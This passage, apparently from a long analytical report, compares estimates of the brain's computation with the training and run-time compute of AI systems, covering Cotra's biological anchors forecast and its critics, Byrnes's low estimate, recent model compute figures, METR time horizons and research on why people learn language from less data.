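A higher brain estimate can raise the neural network anchors in two ways. It raises F directly, and it also raises the number of parameters, and therefore D, because Cotra assumed the ratio of parameters to compute found in existing networks. If D grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a brain estimate a million times higher would raise training compute by a factor of 1e12. The anchor for medium tasks would then be 3e46 FLOPs, far above Cotra's figure for all of evolution.

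The complexity of neurons doesn't by itself justify that second increase. If the extra computation comes from the fixed physics of dendrites, a model that copied it would do more arithmetic per parameter than existing networks but wouldn't need more parameters. The requirement would then rise only a millionfold.

### When developers could afford it

Cotra expected three trends to make training more affordable:

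- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

These trends, combined with the anchors, gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

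### How long a higher requirement would delay AI

If the requirement rises by a factor R and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the delay is

delay in years = log R / log g

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For a millionfold higher requirement, the calculation gives:

- doubling every three years: log₂(1e6) × 3 = 19.9 × 3 ≈ 60 years
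- 3.6-fold growth a year: ln(1e6) / ln(3.6) = 13.8 / 1.28 ≈ 11 years
- 10.7-fold growth a year: ln(1e6) / ln(10.7) = 13.8 / 2.37 ≈ 6 years

The table also includes a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, close to what Cotra's assumptions imply, and two other increases in the requirement. Replacing Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s with the 1e18 FLOP/s needed to run the smallest Branch-ELM for every neuron raises the requirement a thousandfold.

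| Increase in requirement | Delay at a doubling every 3 years | At 2.5-fold a year | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e3 | 30 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1e6 | 60 years | 15 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 1e12 | 120 years | 30 years | 22 years | 12 years |

Which column applies depends on the kind of forecast. Dettmers's slowest assumption, doubling every three years, describes the speed of a single supercomputer. The growth rates for effective compute include rising budgets and better training methods. Better training methods might not help someone simulate each neuron in detail, so that project could take much longer than the last column suggests.

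Growth of 10.7-fold a year may also not last. If physical compute accounts for 3.6-fold of it and chips give 35 per cent more compute per dollar each year, the cost of a training run would rise about 360-fold in six years, for example from $1 billion to about $360 billion.

### Why the date was too late

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in 2022 in *Biological Anchors* and returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then, he wrote, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks she was right to treat compute as the main driver of progress, and close to right about spending and the price of compute. He thinks her main error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while later data suggested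 about 200 per cent, a threefold improvement.

Cotra had relied mostly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of programs that classify images. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than a 2012 network called AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68 per cent a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize for it directly, as they can for a simple benchmark. This adjustment explains a little under a third of her error, measured on a logarithmic scale, and her reliance on the study explains the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

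Alexander's figures for total growth are less reliable. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually improved 10.7-fold. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical compute alone, and multiplying that by a threefold improvement in algorithms gives about 10.7. Cotra's assumptions after 2025, as Epoch AI summarises them, imply only about 2.5-fold growth a year (1.4 for spending × 1.3 for prices × 1.3 for algorithms), and Davidson's original model also had growth of about 2.5-fold.

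The lower figure, 2.5-fold a year, fits the forecast better. Alexander puts the distance to be covered from GPT-3, the 2020 language model that took about 1e23 FLOPs to train, at twelve orders of magnitude. That would take 30 years at 2.5-fold a year, until 2050, or 22 years at 3.6-fold, until 2042. If 2.5 is right, slow algorithmic progress explains a little over half of the gap between expected and actual growth, and physical compute explains the rest. The figure of 10.7 is also approximate, since other estimates from the same trend data put the growth in physical compute at four- to fivefold a year and the total at about 12-fold.

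Alexander also reports that when John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOPs. The lower requirement was based on the assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, not on a new estimate of the brain.

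Some critics noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that such a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model treated growth in algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices as fixed when both were uncertain. This made the forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

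### Bounds instead of dates

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky argues that people shouldn't read Bio Anchors as a prediction of a particular year. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model assumes, with one enormous training run on very long tasks. The model also leaves out possible breakthroughs and obstacles such as a lack of suitable training data. He still thinks it limits which probabilities are reasonable for AI timelines.

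| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33 to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", with enough for almost any training run that seemed necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. This kind of argument can hold even if the anchors are far off, because it needs only a generous upper limit on the compute required. His limits on early dates have held up less well. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 per cent, but by early 2026 that was a common view.

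Neuron complexity casts more doubt on the later bounds. Cotra expected the price of compute to fall by six orders of magnitude before levelling off, so a millionfold higher compute requirement would cancel the entire fall. Under her assumptions, someone who thinks matching a brain takes 1e21 FLOP/s could reasonably doubt that the necessary training would be affordable by 2060, or even by 2100. They would have much less reason to doubt this if AI systems could do human-level work with far less compute.

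## How much compute did AI systems use to reach human-level results?

Some AI systems now match or beat skilled people at programming and mathematics, using far less compute than the high brain estimates. A large open-weight language model from 2026 needs roughly 3e12 FLOP/s to generate text, which is below Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The largest training run with a public estimate took about 5e26 FLOPs, which is 500 times the low estimate for a human lifetime and 1/2,000 of the high one. These figures show how much compute is enough for particular tasks, but they don't measure how much the brain uses. Models still do worse than people at some open-ended and physical work.

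### Comparisons with the retina and visual cortex

Before AI systems could do much general work, researchers compared them with single parts of the brain. They measured the compute used by a program that could already do one part's job, then scaled it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec, for example, estimated that matching the retina takes 1e9 instructions per second. He multiplied this by 75,000, the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's, and got roughly 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

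The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. The retina has very roughly 1e8 neurons and the brain 1e11, so scaling by neuron count instead of weight gives a factor of 1,000 and a total of 1e12. Neither factor is reliable if the rest of the brain does a different kind of work from the retina. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone knows how much compute it would take to reproduce everything the retina does. Some neural networks that predict the output of retinal neurons imply higher estimates, but he relies on these even less. Like the surrogate networks for cortical neurons, they may reproduce detail that the brain doesn't need.

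The visual cortex looks more like the rest of the cortex, but its job is harder to define. Suppose it classifies ten pictures a second, as ResNet-152 could do with 1e11 FLOP/s. The visual cortex is about a fifth of the cortex, so if it did nothing but classify pictures, the whole cortex would need about 5e11 FLOP/s. If classifying took up only 1 per cent of the visual cortex, the figure would be 5e13, and at 0.1 per cent it would be 5e14. Nobody knows the right percentage, because the visual cortex also handles motion, depth and much else. Carlsmith treats such comparisons as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

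### Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues for a figure near the bottom of that range. He asks how much compute it would take to run an AI system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years making it efficient.

He starts from Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate and lowers two inputs. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15, because the higher number partly depends on treating all neurons like cortical pyramidal cells, which have unusually many synapses. With an average firing rate close to 0.1 per second, this gives 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second. He then allows one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. Part of his reason is a model in which dendritic spikes let a pyramidal neuron compute a few ANDs and ORs, which could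 take much less than one FLOP per incoming spike. Dettmers, by contrast, used dendritic spikes to argue for an estimate of 1e21.

Byrnes also thinks that running the brain's learning algorithm directly would take perhaps 100 times less compute than simulating the neurons that run it, though he doesn't justify that number. He compares the simulation to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A 3-gigahertz PC had trouble running a nearly perfect imitation of the console, while 25-megahertz PCs could run imperfect ones that played the same games. The nearly perfect version therefore needed a clock about 120 times as fast. But even the imperfect versions needed a faster clock than the console, so the example supports his point about unnecessary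 detail more than the idea that a computer could do the brain's job with less compute than the brain.

He concludes that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit, and gives a 75 per cent probability that one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, would be enough. The median answer from the 108 people who had responded to a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3e17.

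Memory is the most serious practical objection. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and in 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain compute, expects training to require about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory, not arithmetic. As Byrnes understands him, Cannell also thinks that storing the brain's information more compactly would increase the compute needed to use it.

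Byrnes replied that if this were right, the brain should do more with each FLOP than a compact language model does. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3e11 FLOPs for one step of reading and learning, while the part of the cortex that does similar work uses 3e12 for one thought, ten times as much. However, 3e11 covers only the reading. Learning adds about twice that, bringing GPT-3's total to about 9e11 and reducing the difference to about threefold. "One thought" is also too vague a unit for a threefold difference to mean much.

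A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large blocks of mostly nonzero numbers. If each synapse receives a spike once every ten seconds, nearly all of the numbers in a brain-like program are zero at any moment, and the card would run it much more slowly. Byrnes is most unsure about software, because researchers might fail to discover some principle that makes the brain efficient and use several orders of magnitude more compute to make up for it.

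### Run-time compute of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so

run-time compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

"Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At 50 tokens per second, it needs

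2 × 3.2e10 × 50 = 3.2e12 FLOP/s

The table compares this with GPT-3 and with a hypothetical closed model. Five tokens per second is roughly the pace of speech.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOPs per token | FLOP/s at 5 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75e11 | 3.5e11 | 2e12 | 2e13 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 3.2e10 | 6.4e10 | 3e11 | 3e12 |
| Closed model (assumed size) | 1e12 | 2e12 | 1e13 | 1e14 |

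The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the last row is only an illustration with a deliberately large number. The resulting compute is still just a tenth of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s and a ten-millionth of 1e21 FLOP/s.

The formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which is substantial in very long documents. It also counts only the tokens a model writes. A model working on a large program may read ten or more tokens for each one it writes, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. Kimi K2.5 might therefore average 3e13 FLOP/s or more on such work, which is still near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

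### Training compute from GPT-3 to 2026

Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the total was 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOPs. The table lists this total with those of later models and the two lifetime totals from the previous section, 1e24 FLOPs for a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s and 1e30 for one that performs 1e21.

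| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Compared with 1e24 | Compared with 1e30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | A third | 3 million times less |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 21 times more | 48,000 times less |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 38 times more | 26,000 times less |
| Grok-3 (estimate) | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 460 times more | 2,200 times less |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 times more | 2,000 times less |
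| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | At most 1e26 | At most 100 times more | At least 10,000 times less |

The figures for GPT-4, Llama and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI's list of models that took more than 1e25 FLOPs to train. Epoch AI calculated Llama's figure from the model's size and training data, and GPT-4's less precisely from the hardware and the length of the run. For some other closed models, it had to estimate compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

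The Claude figure comes from the developer, Anthropic. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's December 2026 statement and adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones could have used more. Even a run of 1e27 FLOPs would be a thousandth of 1e30. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks companies to publish the compute behind each model, which would replace most of these estimates with facts.

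More capable models haven't always needed more compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by focusing on the later stages of training. According to Anthropic, some Claude models trained with at most 1e26 FLOPs were among the most capable available when it released them.

### What the systems can do

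METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

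The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The horizons are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which is lower than most employers would accept from a person.

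In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The question, open for about 90 years, was whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a computer-checkable version, that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time.

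### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents, each a copy of an AI system working on its own part of the task, took 88 hours to find that proof. Together, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break. A fair comparison with people therefore has to include the total compute as well as the compute per agent.

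OpenAI hasn't published the number of FLOPs, but there are two rough ways to estimate it. One assumes that each agent used a model with a trillion active parameters and wrote 50 tokens per second. The other starts from the cost, which ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts in the millions of dollars. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $3 million buys a million chip-hours at up to about 1e15 FLOP/s per chip.

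| Basis | Total (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 agents at 1e14 FLOP/s each | 3e23 |
| $3 million of H100 time at full speed | 4e24 |
| Brains at 1e15 FLOP/s for 880,000 hours | 3e24 |
| Brains at 1e21 FLOP/s for 880,000 hours | 3e30 |

On either estimate of their compute, the agents used no more than about what the same number of brains would use on the low brain estimate. They used roughly a million times less than on the high one. But one mathematician working for 88 hours at 1e15 FLOP/s would use only 3e20 FLOPs, and the agents together used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Counting only the run-time compute of a single model would greatly understate the compute used to produce the proof.

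The estimates leave out the compute that OpenAI used to train the model and to run any earlier attempts that failed. On the human side, they leave out the work of the many mathematicians who had tried the problem without solving it, and the decades each of them had spent learning.

### Where the models fall short

Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

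Epoch AI found something similar in November 2026 when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of test scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Physical work is another gap, as nobody has shown that a robot can do all the kinds people do. Driverless cars already carry passengers in several cities, but driving is a narrow skill that needs no hands, and a system that drives well might be useless at cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Training data for physical work is expensive to collect, as Dettmers points out, so a lack of compute may not be the main obstacle.

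### What the results put a limit on

If a system that runs on 3e12 FLOP/s completes a task, the task requires at most 3e12 FLOP/s. This upper limit has been falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although some of that comes from cheaper hardware.

The limit applies only to the compute needed for the task. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano observed that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person. Byrnes checked this roughly by comparing a chess network of under 50 million parameters with a honey bee's billion or so synapses. A person still uses a human brain to play chess, and the network's size is almost no evidence of how much computation that brain performs.

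The results in this section are all consistent with the brain performing 1e21 FLOP/s, because the brain might do a great deal that these tasks don't need, or work in a way that takes a lot of compute to copy on a computer. The results do show that a machine doesn't need 1e21 FLOP/s to write software or prove theorems at a high level. They put no upper limit on the compute needed for tasks that models still do badly.

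### Do models borrow human thinking?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so human brains did some of the thinking behind the models' results. On this view, counting only the compute of the training run leaves out most of the computation behind those results.

The omitted part could be very large. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, Llama 3.1-405B's 3.8e25 FLOPs correspond to about 1.6e13 tokens of training data. If people had written all of it at one token per second, they would have spent about 500,000 person-years writing. Brains that perform 1e15 FLOP/s would have used 1.6e28 FLOPs in that time, about 400 times the compute of the training run. At 1e21 FLOP/s, they would have used 1.6e34 FLOPs.

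These totals overstate how much the model benefits from writers' brain computation, because text records only a small part of what happens in a writer's brain, and much of the text on the web is repetitive. People also learn from others' work. A mathematics student learns in a few years what others took centuries to work out, and the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOPs doesn't include the computation in those earlier brains either. But a model learns from far more text than any person could read, a difference the next section discusses.

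None of this changes the limit on run-time compute, because a trained model can write a program without further help from the brains that produced its training data. The limit on training compute also holds for a developer, since the text already exists and nobody has to repeat the thinking behind it. The objection matters more for abilities that people haven't written down. If models can only recombine recorded human thought, going beyond it might take far more compute than these training runs used.

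Some AI systems have exceeded human-level results. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and played better than any person.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear example because mathematicians dispute the credit. ClawBeat reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge think their earlier research, which they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool, may have influenced the result. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies seeing their unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts to the tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model.

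The Go and mathematics examples prove only so much because a program can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding successful attempts instead of giving it human examples. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to follow. The models in METR's trial failed at a similar task, designing a useful new test. The borrowing objection is therefore weak for work with checkable answers but still reasonable for open-ended work.

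## Does neuron complexity explain why people learn from less data?

There is little evidence so far that neuron complexity explains why people learn from less data. By the age of thirteen, a person has heard roughly 130 million words, while a large language model may be trained on nearly 100,000 times as many. Models trained on 100 million words come fairly close to people on a standard grammar test but score near chance on tests of everyday knowledge. Artificial networks with dendrite-like wiring need far fewer adjustable connections, but that doesn't mean they need less data. Inborn structure, built-in rewards and the brain's enormous number of synapses are rival explanations, and none requires complex neurons.

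### The size of the gap

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. For language, the simplest measure of data is the number of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, a thirteen-year-old has heard about 130 million. Reading adds comparatively little, since 50 books a year, at 50,000 words each, come to only 2.5 million words.

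Llama 3.1-405B's 1.6e13 training tokens are about 1.2e13 words, more than 90,000 times the teenager's total. That ratio overstates the gap for any single skill, because the model also learned several languages, programming and much recorded knowledge that no teenager has.

Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1e14 bytes, though that rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Llama's training text is about 6e13 bytes, at four bytes per token. Yann LeCun has used similar figures to argue that children do learn from a lot of data. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be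 essential for learning a language from so few words.

Evolution's head start complicates this comparison, as it did the lifetime compute figure. The genome's 750 million bytes are far too few to list the strengths of 1e14 synapses, so a baby can't inherit much detailed knowledge. But the genome could specify the brain's general layout, its learning rules and what a child finds rewarding. Part of a language model's training may have to make up for not having these.

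### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the 2026 contest and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the text.

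The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and checks whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

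GPT-BERT was trained on more passes through its text than the ten that the rules now allow. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score under that limit on the public leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent. Progress under that limit has been slow. In the 2025 contest, the best 100-million-word entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a retrained GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

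An AI system did the research behind the leading model trained on 10 million words as of September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their Qiushi Engine reached an overall score of 42.25, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The overall score combines nine measures, two of which compare the model with human readers and learners. On BLiMP, the ten models they list scored only 67 to 73 per cent.

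*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports both scores and compute. Its models run each token through the same block of weights 16 or 24 times, which adds computation but few parameters.

| Test | Guessing (%) | 10 million words (%) | 100 million words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Properties of things and categories (COMPS) | 50 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
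| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Keeping track of what is in which box | 20 | 24.5 | 32.7 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | | 1.8e17 | 4.4e19 |

The smaller model took 21 minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor, and the larger one took 64 processor-hours. Training Llama 3.1-405B took nearly a million times as much compute as training the larger model.

A human-sized amount of text is almost enough for a language model to learn basic grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Rarer constructions are much harder to learn. Bazin and colleagues describe a model that scored 65 per cent on a test of rare constructions after 10 million words, and hardly beat chance at forming questions even after 50 million. Another study found that models trained on 100 million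 words were far worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unstated rules of conversation. Models trained on this little text also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The circuits for this seem to form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 15 times what a teenager has heard.

The low scores for everyday knowledge may partly reflect an unfair test, since a child learns what happens to a dropped cup by dropping one. Adding pictures hasn't helped yet. In 2025 the best model with images averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, well below the best text-only model, although the organisers' image data may have limited its score. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new contest that will test whether models can learn more efficiently from images and language together.

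### Can more computation replace data?

If neurons are complex, the brain does more computation for each word it hears and might learn more from it. Even at 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 4e23 FLOPs in thirteen years, or 3e15 per word heard. That is about 7,000 times the 4e11 per word of text that the larger model in the table used. At 1e21 FLOP/s, the ratio would be a million times larger. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, but it could still use far more on each word than these models do.

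Researchers have tested whether extra compute can get more out of the same text, and rereading alone soon stops helping. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the benefit fades quickly after that. When Gülbahar and colleagues gave an ordinary model 50 passes through 100 million words instead of ten, its average score fell from 63.5 to 56.7. It had probably overfitted, learning the details of its training text at the expense of general patterns.

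Better methods make extra compute more useful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, this would match a standard method with 5.2 times as much data. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a series of 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens, each learning partly from the predictions of the one before. After 960 passes in total, the combined models predicted text as well as a basic method would with 12.9 times the data. The training took about 1e21 FLOPs by the usual formula.

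The benefit was already levelling off, since 256 passes had given a twelvefold gain. If a 12.9-fold gain carried over to a model like Llama, the model would still need about 7,000 times as many tokens as a teenager hears. So extra compute can replace some data, but the methods tested so far are still far less data-efficient than people. These methods add compute through larger models and more training, and don't require complex neurons.

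### What dendrites might contribute

Dendrites could let each cell store more. If inputs on the same branch reinforce one another, the cell's response depends on which synapses share a branch, so the arrangement of synapses holds information as well as their strengths. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a simulated human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron, and that being able to produce more of them gives a cell more storage. This might help people remember more, but a learner with more storage doesn't necessarily find better general rules in a few examples, and may just memorise the examples.

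Separate branches could also protect old memories. In an ordinary network, learning a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes a network whose units have dendrites that adjust the unit's activity to suit the current task, so that different tasks rely on different units. This network learned several tasks far better than an ordinary network with 500,000 more parameters, but only a few of its units could be active at once, which may account for some of the benefit. Protecting old memories could save data if a learner would otherwise have to keep practising old skills. However, language models that use only some of their parameters for each token achieve a similar separation without dendrites.

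Another possibility is that dendrites carry error signals. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each connection should change. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expects the brain to do something similar, with different parts of a neuron's dendrites handling its ordinary input and the error. He thought this kind of learning would need at most 10 to 100 times as much compute as one FLOP per spike through a synapse. Such learning would explain how brains learn, but not why they need less data than artificial networks, which already use backpropagation.

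Dendrites may also exist mainly for other reasons. They make room for synapses, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes that they may also reduce the resources needed for communication by processing inputs locally.

### Fewer parameters or less data?

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) tested dendrite-like wiring on six image datasets, including the clothing images and photographs that Jones and Kording used. Each artificial neuron works like the earlier two-layer model, with each dendrite receiving a few inputs and sending its output to a single cell body.

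This wiring greatly reduces the number of parameters. For example, if every unit connects to everything in the layer before, a network with 784 input pixels, 1,000 dendrites and 100 cell bodies needs 884,000 weights between the pixels and the cell bodies. If each dendrite receives only 16 pixels and connects to one cell body, the network needs 17,000.

Chavlis and Poirazi found that dendritic networks needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than ordinary networks to match their best accuracy. The dendritic networks' best accuracy was only slightly higher, but they also overfitted less and coped better with noisy images. Much of the benefit came from limiting the inputs to each dendrite, because networks whose dendrites received the whole image saved no parameters at the same accuracy. Ordinary networks with restricted inputs improved too, though the dendritic ones still performed better.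 Deeper versions also worked well, but the experiments didn't cover language or models close to the size of current AI systems.

Each artificial dendrite is an ordinary point neuron, with no NMDA receptors or dendritic spikes. The benefit came from the sparse wiring, which takes less compute than full connections. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, borrowed another feature that takes little compute, dividing each unit's input weights by the number of its inputs. If dendrites help learning through features like these, that is no reason to raise a brain compute estimate.

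These experiments mainly measured parameter efficiency, or how few adjustable numbers a network needs to reach a given accuracy. To measure sample efficiency, researchers would have to train the networks on fewer and fewer images and see how quickly their accuracy fell. The dendritic networks overfit less, which suggests they would do well, but higher sample efficiency can come with lower parameter efficiency. For example, people learn from far less text than Llama 3.1-405B, but the brain has about 250 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

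### Other explanations

In his 2019 essay *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring that evolution has shaped. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. He thinks the genome contains compact rules for building a brain that learns quickly. Noam Chomsky had long argued that some grammar is inborn, because what children hear fits many possible grammars, yet they settle on the same one. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that inborn grammar is necessary. Inborn structure explains reading and programming less convincingly, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically.

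Marblestone has emphasised objectives instead. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that the brain optimises many objectives, which vary between regions and change as a child develops. For instance, a baby who finds faces and voices rewarding will pay attention to the most useful examples to learn from. A language model spends most of its training on one objective, predicting the next token.

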